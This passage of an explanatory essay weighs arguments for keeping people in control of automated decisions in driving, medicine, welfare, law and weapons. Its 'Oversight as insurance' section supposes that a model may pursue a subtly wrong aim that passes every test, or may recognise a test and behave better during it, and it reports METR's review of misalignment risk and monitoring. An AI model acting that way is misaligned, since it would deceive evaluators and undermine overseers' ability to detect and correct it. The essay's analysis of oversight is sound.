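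Crashes are also unusually easy to count, because an injured cyclist, the police and the insurer all know at once that something has gone wrong. Removing people from a system is less dangerous when outsiders will report its mistakes within hours. Even with driverless cars, less visible faults can last longer. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, found from its bus cameras that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past buses that had stopped for children. Waymo recalled its software to fix the problem.

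Waymo hasn't removed everyone either. When a car's software can't interpret a situation, such as a blocked lane, it can send a question to a remote worker. The worker answers or suggests a route, and the car continues to drive itself. In early 2026 Waymo said it had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The injury figures therefore come from cars with this help available, and we can't tell from them how safe the cars would be without it.

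A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave some idea of what happens when people can't respond in time. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm this. The lights were out across much of the city, and the cars sent so many requests at once that the replies came late. Some cars waited in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions with less delay.

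## Is a person required even where the machine decides better?

Waymo's cars still get help from remote workers. Suppose a later system needed none, and suppose machines also made better decisions than any person or team in medicine, welfare and the courts. People would then no longer be needed in practice to make those decisions, so any reason to require them would have to hold however accurate the machine was. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several such reasons, but most of these reasons support keeping a person somewhere in the system rather than requiring a person to decide each case.

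### Someone to answer for the harm

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, because they could have foreseen and controlled it. But a system that learns may do things that neither of them could have predicted. This suggests an argument for a human decision-maker:

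1. When a decision seriously harms someone, somebody should be answerable for it.
2. People are answerable only for what they could foresee and control.
3. Nobody can foresee or control what a learning machine decides in a particular case.
4. So a person should make the decision.

Matthias did not go that far. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

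The second premise is too strong. The law makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes at work, even though employers can't predict those mistakes. A hospital that adopts software knowing that it is wrong in 1% of cases can likewise take responsibility for that decision and compensate the patients the software harms. The company behind IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening system, says it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses.

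Compensation doesn't give people everything they may want. A hospital director can explain why the hospital bought the software, but perhaps not why it refused a particular patient, and a grieving family may want someone to blame. But we already accept this in other cases. When a well-tested drug has a rare fatal side effect, there may be nobody to blame, and we don't conclude that doctors should prescribe a less safe drug.

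### What a doctor would still answer for

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two American doctors, made a medical version of the argument in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. Both had worked on the trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who were using it, and their case doesn't depend on doctors being better at diagnosis. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports their view that treatment often has no single correct answer. Patients differ from the people in clinical trials in their other illnesses, circumstances and wishes. Good care therefore sometimes departs from the technically correct answer, they argue, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

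Parsons and Rodman add that doctors own a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. A doctor who approves the software's plan without thinking would fail this test.

Part of their case is practical. They write that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". If this improves care, a trial should be able to detect it, and the argument would fail if the software's patients did better. Having something to lose can also make care worse, since doctors who fear a lawsuit may order unnecessary tests.

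In August, the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and their co-authors took the opposite view in JAMA, another medical journal. According to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, they argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. An investor and a health technology executive have an obvious interest in that conclusion. But if it is right, keeping a doctor accountable for these decisions harms patients' health, and defenders of accountability need to decide how much harm is acceptable.

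Less may be lost by requiring a person if the doctor is responsible for the overall plan and leaves parts of it to software. Doctors already take responsibility for treatment based on blood tests they did not run and could not check.

### A hearing and reasons

Another argument starts from the person on the receiving end of a decision:

1. Someone whom an institution jails or refuses a benefit has a right to put their case and to get reasons.
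2. Only a person can listen to a case and give reasons of their own.
3. So a person should make the decision.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines this and other grounds for such a right, including accuracy, individual treatment and wider effects on society, and concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. He thinks the disagreement is mostly about when people take part, rather than whether they do, because people design machine decisions and choose their data. He also warns that insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a model that was very good at predicting which homes had dangerous water pipes. People chose where to dig instead, and the city found far fewer bad pipes for the same amount of digging.

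Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a risk score s is calibrated if

P(outcome | score = s) = s

so that, for example, 20% of the people with a score of 20% turn out to have committed fraud. Huq's right is broader and also covers fair procedure, privacy and equality.

People need broader protection than calibration, because calibration protects groups better than individuals. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on housing assistance when an automated background check flagged her by mistake. An official who took the trouble to look into it found the error. A perfectly calibrated system could make the same mistake, since calibration allows for some errors, so Taylor would still need a way to say that the record was wrong.

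Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on legal due process. Such a right doesn't require a person to make the original decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software wrongly refuses 30 of 1,000 claims and officials would wrongly refuse 80. Having officials decide every claim gives everyone a human decision but leads to 50 more wrongful refusals. If the software decides and officials hear appeals, 15 of the 30 people wrongly refused might appeal and 10 might succeed, leaving 20 wrongful refusals. Random audits could find some of the 15 who never appeal.

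Having a person sign the decision may not satisfy the demand for reasons either. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review and sign each draft, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. Five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript, so the referee would be accepting the ruling's reasons rather than working them out. A claimant might do better with an openly automated ruling and a real hearing on appeal.

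### Authority over other people

Courts and tax offices can force people to do things, and being right doesn't by itself give anyone permission to do that:

1. Power over people is legitimate only if they have authorised it through a fair procedure and can take it back.
2. Making better decisions is no substitute for that authorisation.
3. So a machine may not rule people merely because it decides better than they do.

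The philosopher David Estlund states the second premise as a reply to any expert who wants to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

The conclusion is plausible, but it only requires people to choose the rules and keep the power to withdraw them. Parliaments already let unelected central bankers set interest rates, and some let cameras trigger speeding fines. A parliament could also authorise software to decide benefit claims without a person handling them.

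But people can lose the practical ability to use that power. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can't easily switch its software off, and voters can't object to something they don't understand. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Democratic authority may therefore require an agency to keep some people who understand the work and could take it over, even if they decide few cases.

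### Whose values count

Many decisions trade one good thing against another. A screening programme that catches more cancers may also recall more healthy women, and a cancer treatment may lengthen a patient's life but make it more painful. This gives a further argument:

1. No measure of accuracy can settle how much each of these things is worth.
2. The people who will live with the result have the best claim to settle it.
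3. So they should choose, however well a machine predicts the consequences.

A defender of the machine can reply that it could predict patients' values too. When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would want. A 2006 review found that relatives and other stand-ins guessed correctly only 68% of the time, and some ethicists have proposed using software to make more accurate predictions. That seems a good idea for unconscious patients if it works. But a patient who can speak has a claim to make the choice, as well as an interest in getting the outcome they would have chosen, just as citizens would still have a claim to vote even if a poll could forecast the election perfectly.

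This argument gives the choice to the patient, so it supports a doctor's involvement only so far as the doctor helps the patient choose. It also doesn't cover cases where the people affected disagree, as they will about who gets the last place in a home care programme. Those cases need a fair public procedure, which raises the question of authority again.

Huq would keep machines out of decisions that require morally charged judgments, but people disagree about which decisions those are. He treats bail as largely a matter of prediction. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that deciding about people always involves special emotional and moral considerations, and that the usual case for replacing flawed humans with machines leaves these out. A bail forecast can't settle how much risk justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. But a legislature could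 set that threshold for everyone, which might be fairer than letting each judge choose.

### What the law requires

European law has two main rules on human involvement, and neither requires a person to make every important decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can express a view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

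An organisation might try to escape Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision. Official guidance says that a token signature isn't enough, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* says that there is no standard for judging the quality of human review.

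Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, public benefits and medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. A human on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in, can usually meet these requirements. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the Act also generally requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

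Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

American law has been more tentative. Huq cites a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court that a risk score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. The ruling keeps a judge involved in the decision but sets no minimum for how much thought the judge must give it.

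### Autonomous weapons after Geneva

Countries have discussed human control of weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The UN describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. On November 21, 2026, a conference of the convention's members in Geneva failed to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Because the convention works by consensus, opposition from the United States and Russia blocked the proposal. The members instead gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to write an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

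The United States favoured voluntary rules, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the draft rules on autonomous weapons that were under discussion in August. They would have required human judgement and control, realistic testing and adequate predictability, and banned the use of any weapon whose effects its users couldn't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Since these weapons pick their targets without human intervention, people would have to exercise much of that control beforehand, for instance when a commander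 decides what kind of target a weapon may attack, where and for how long.

The ICRC also wanted the draft to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target in the morning and full of civilians by the afternoon, and a weapon released in between might not detect the change.

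These are mostly practical objections. The ICRC doubts that a machine could reliably recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, but better machines might one day do so. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because they don't act out of fear or anger. The objection about accountability would remain even then. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed a line in an earlier draft stating that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. Under that principle, a commander has to answer for an attack however accurate the weapon is.

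### Oversight that people can't perform

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, objects that many rules on human oversight make matters worse. In a 2022 paper he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people can't do what most of these policies ask. The evidence that reviewers miss machine errors largely supports him. Under such a policy, an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the official who reviews its output, and avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all.

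Article 14 of the AI Act is open to this criticism. It requires systems to be designed to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the doctors in Lahore had taken a course on evaluating AI and still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public and its representatives would then review the plan. This process would probably have been more useful in the Robodebt affair than another official checking letters, since the averaging rule itself was unlawful.

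His objection is strongest against oversight meant to catch errors. An official who hears an appeal may still give the claimant a fair hearing without being more accurate than the software. But an official with no time to read the file cannot improve accuracy or give a fair hearing, so even a requirement based on principle needs some evidence that people can carry it out.

Oversight can also be unfair to the overseer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This person protects the technology and the company behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little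 practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane. Public accounts focused more on their mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

The case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 partly fits the description. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the employee who was supposed to be watching the road pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. Federal investigators found that Uber's software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee did have some control, though, having a working brake pedal but looking at a phone. Still, Uber had given one person a long, monotonous monitoring job, which people are known to do badly.

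Elish's point is a problem for the argument from responsibility. If an institution adds a person only so that someone can be answerable, and doesn't give that person the time, information and authority to change the outcome, it has picked someone to blame and Matthias's gap remains open.

### Oversight as insurance

So far we have assumed that the machine decides better. In practice we would infer this from tests, which might miss something. A system might pursue a slightly wrong aim that gives the right answers in every test but bad ones later. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave better during it. Human control then works like insurance, which we pay for every year but which helps only if things go badly wrong.

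Let p be the probability that the system has a serious hidden flaw, L the harm the flaw would do if nobody intervened, r the share of that harm that human control would prevent, and c the cost of the control, including good decisions that people delay or spoil. The control is worth having if

p × r × L > c

Suppose human control causes 100 extra mistakes a year, a hidden flaw would cause 50,000, and people would prevent half of those. Human control then prevents more mistakes than it causes, on average, if the chance of a flaw that year is above 0.4%. A comparison of average accuracy would show only the 100 extra mistakes, because the flaw doesn't appear in the test. But if people would prevent only 2% of the flaw's mistakes, the chance of a flaw has to exceed 10%. Green's objection matters here too, because it is an argument that the share people would prevent is small.

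Requiring a person to sign off on every decision may add little to r. People are more likely to limit the damage if they can stop the system, reverse what it has done and run the service without it for a while. They also need a source of information that the system can't influence.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that p is hard to pin down for the most advanced models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, L will grow as models improve, and nobody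 yet has good evidence that p is falling fast enough to make up for it.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The review therefore strengthens the case for monitoring but casts doubt on how well Anthropic's monitoring works.

This is a practical argument. A reliable way to check a model's aims would weaken it, but would not weaken the argument from democratic authority.

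### The November 2026 dispute

Leaders of AI companies argued about this in public in November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, they reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that the cars are safer.

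Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one that people will want AI to take over decisions that lives depend on. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Anthropic's rivals defended human control, mostly without naming the company. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that people share this view because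 they think it inevitable, not because they think it good.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports Amodei's view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Amodei opposes AI governing society, but thinks it is often desirable for AI to complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wants people to supervise AI that builds more advanced AI, because AI's abilities could otherwise grow faster than anyone can control. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its original report.

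Amodei, Wang and Altman take similar public positions on governing society. The harder cases fall between completing a task and governing. Software can decide a benefit claim from beginning to end, but the decision is also an exercise of state power over someone who may not be able to pay the rent. The comparison with cars doesn't help much here, because everyone agrees that a crash is bad, while people disagree about who deserves help. Amodei's criticism of slogans applies to every company in the dispute, including his own, until each says which decisions of this kind it would refuse to automate even if its model made them better than people do.
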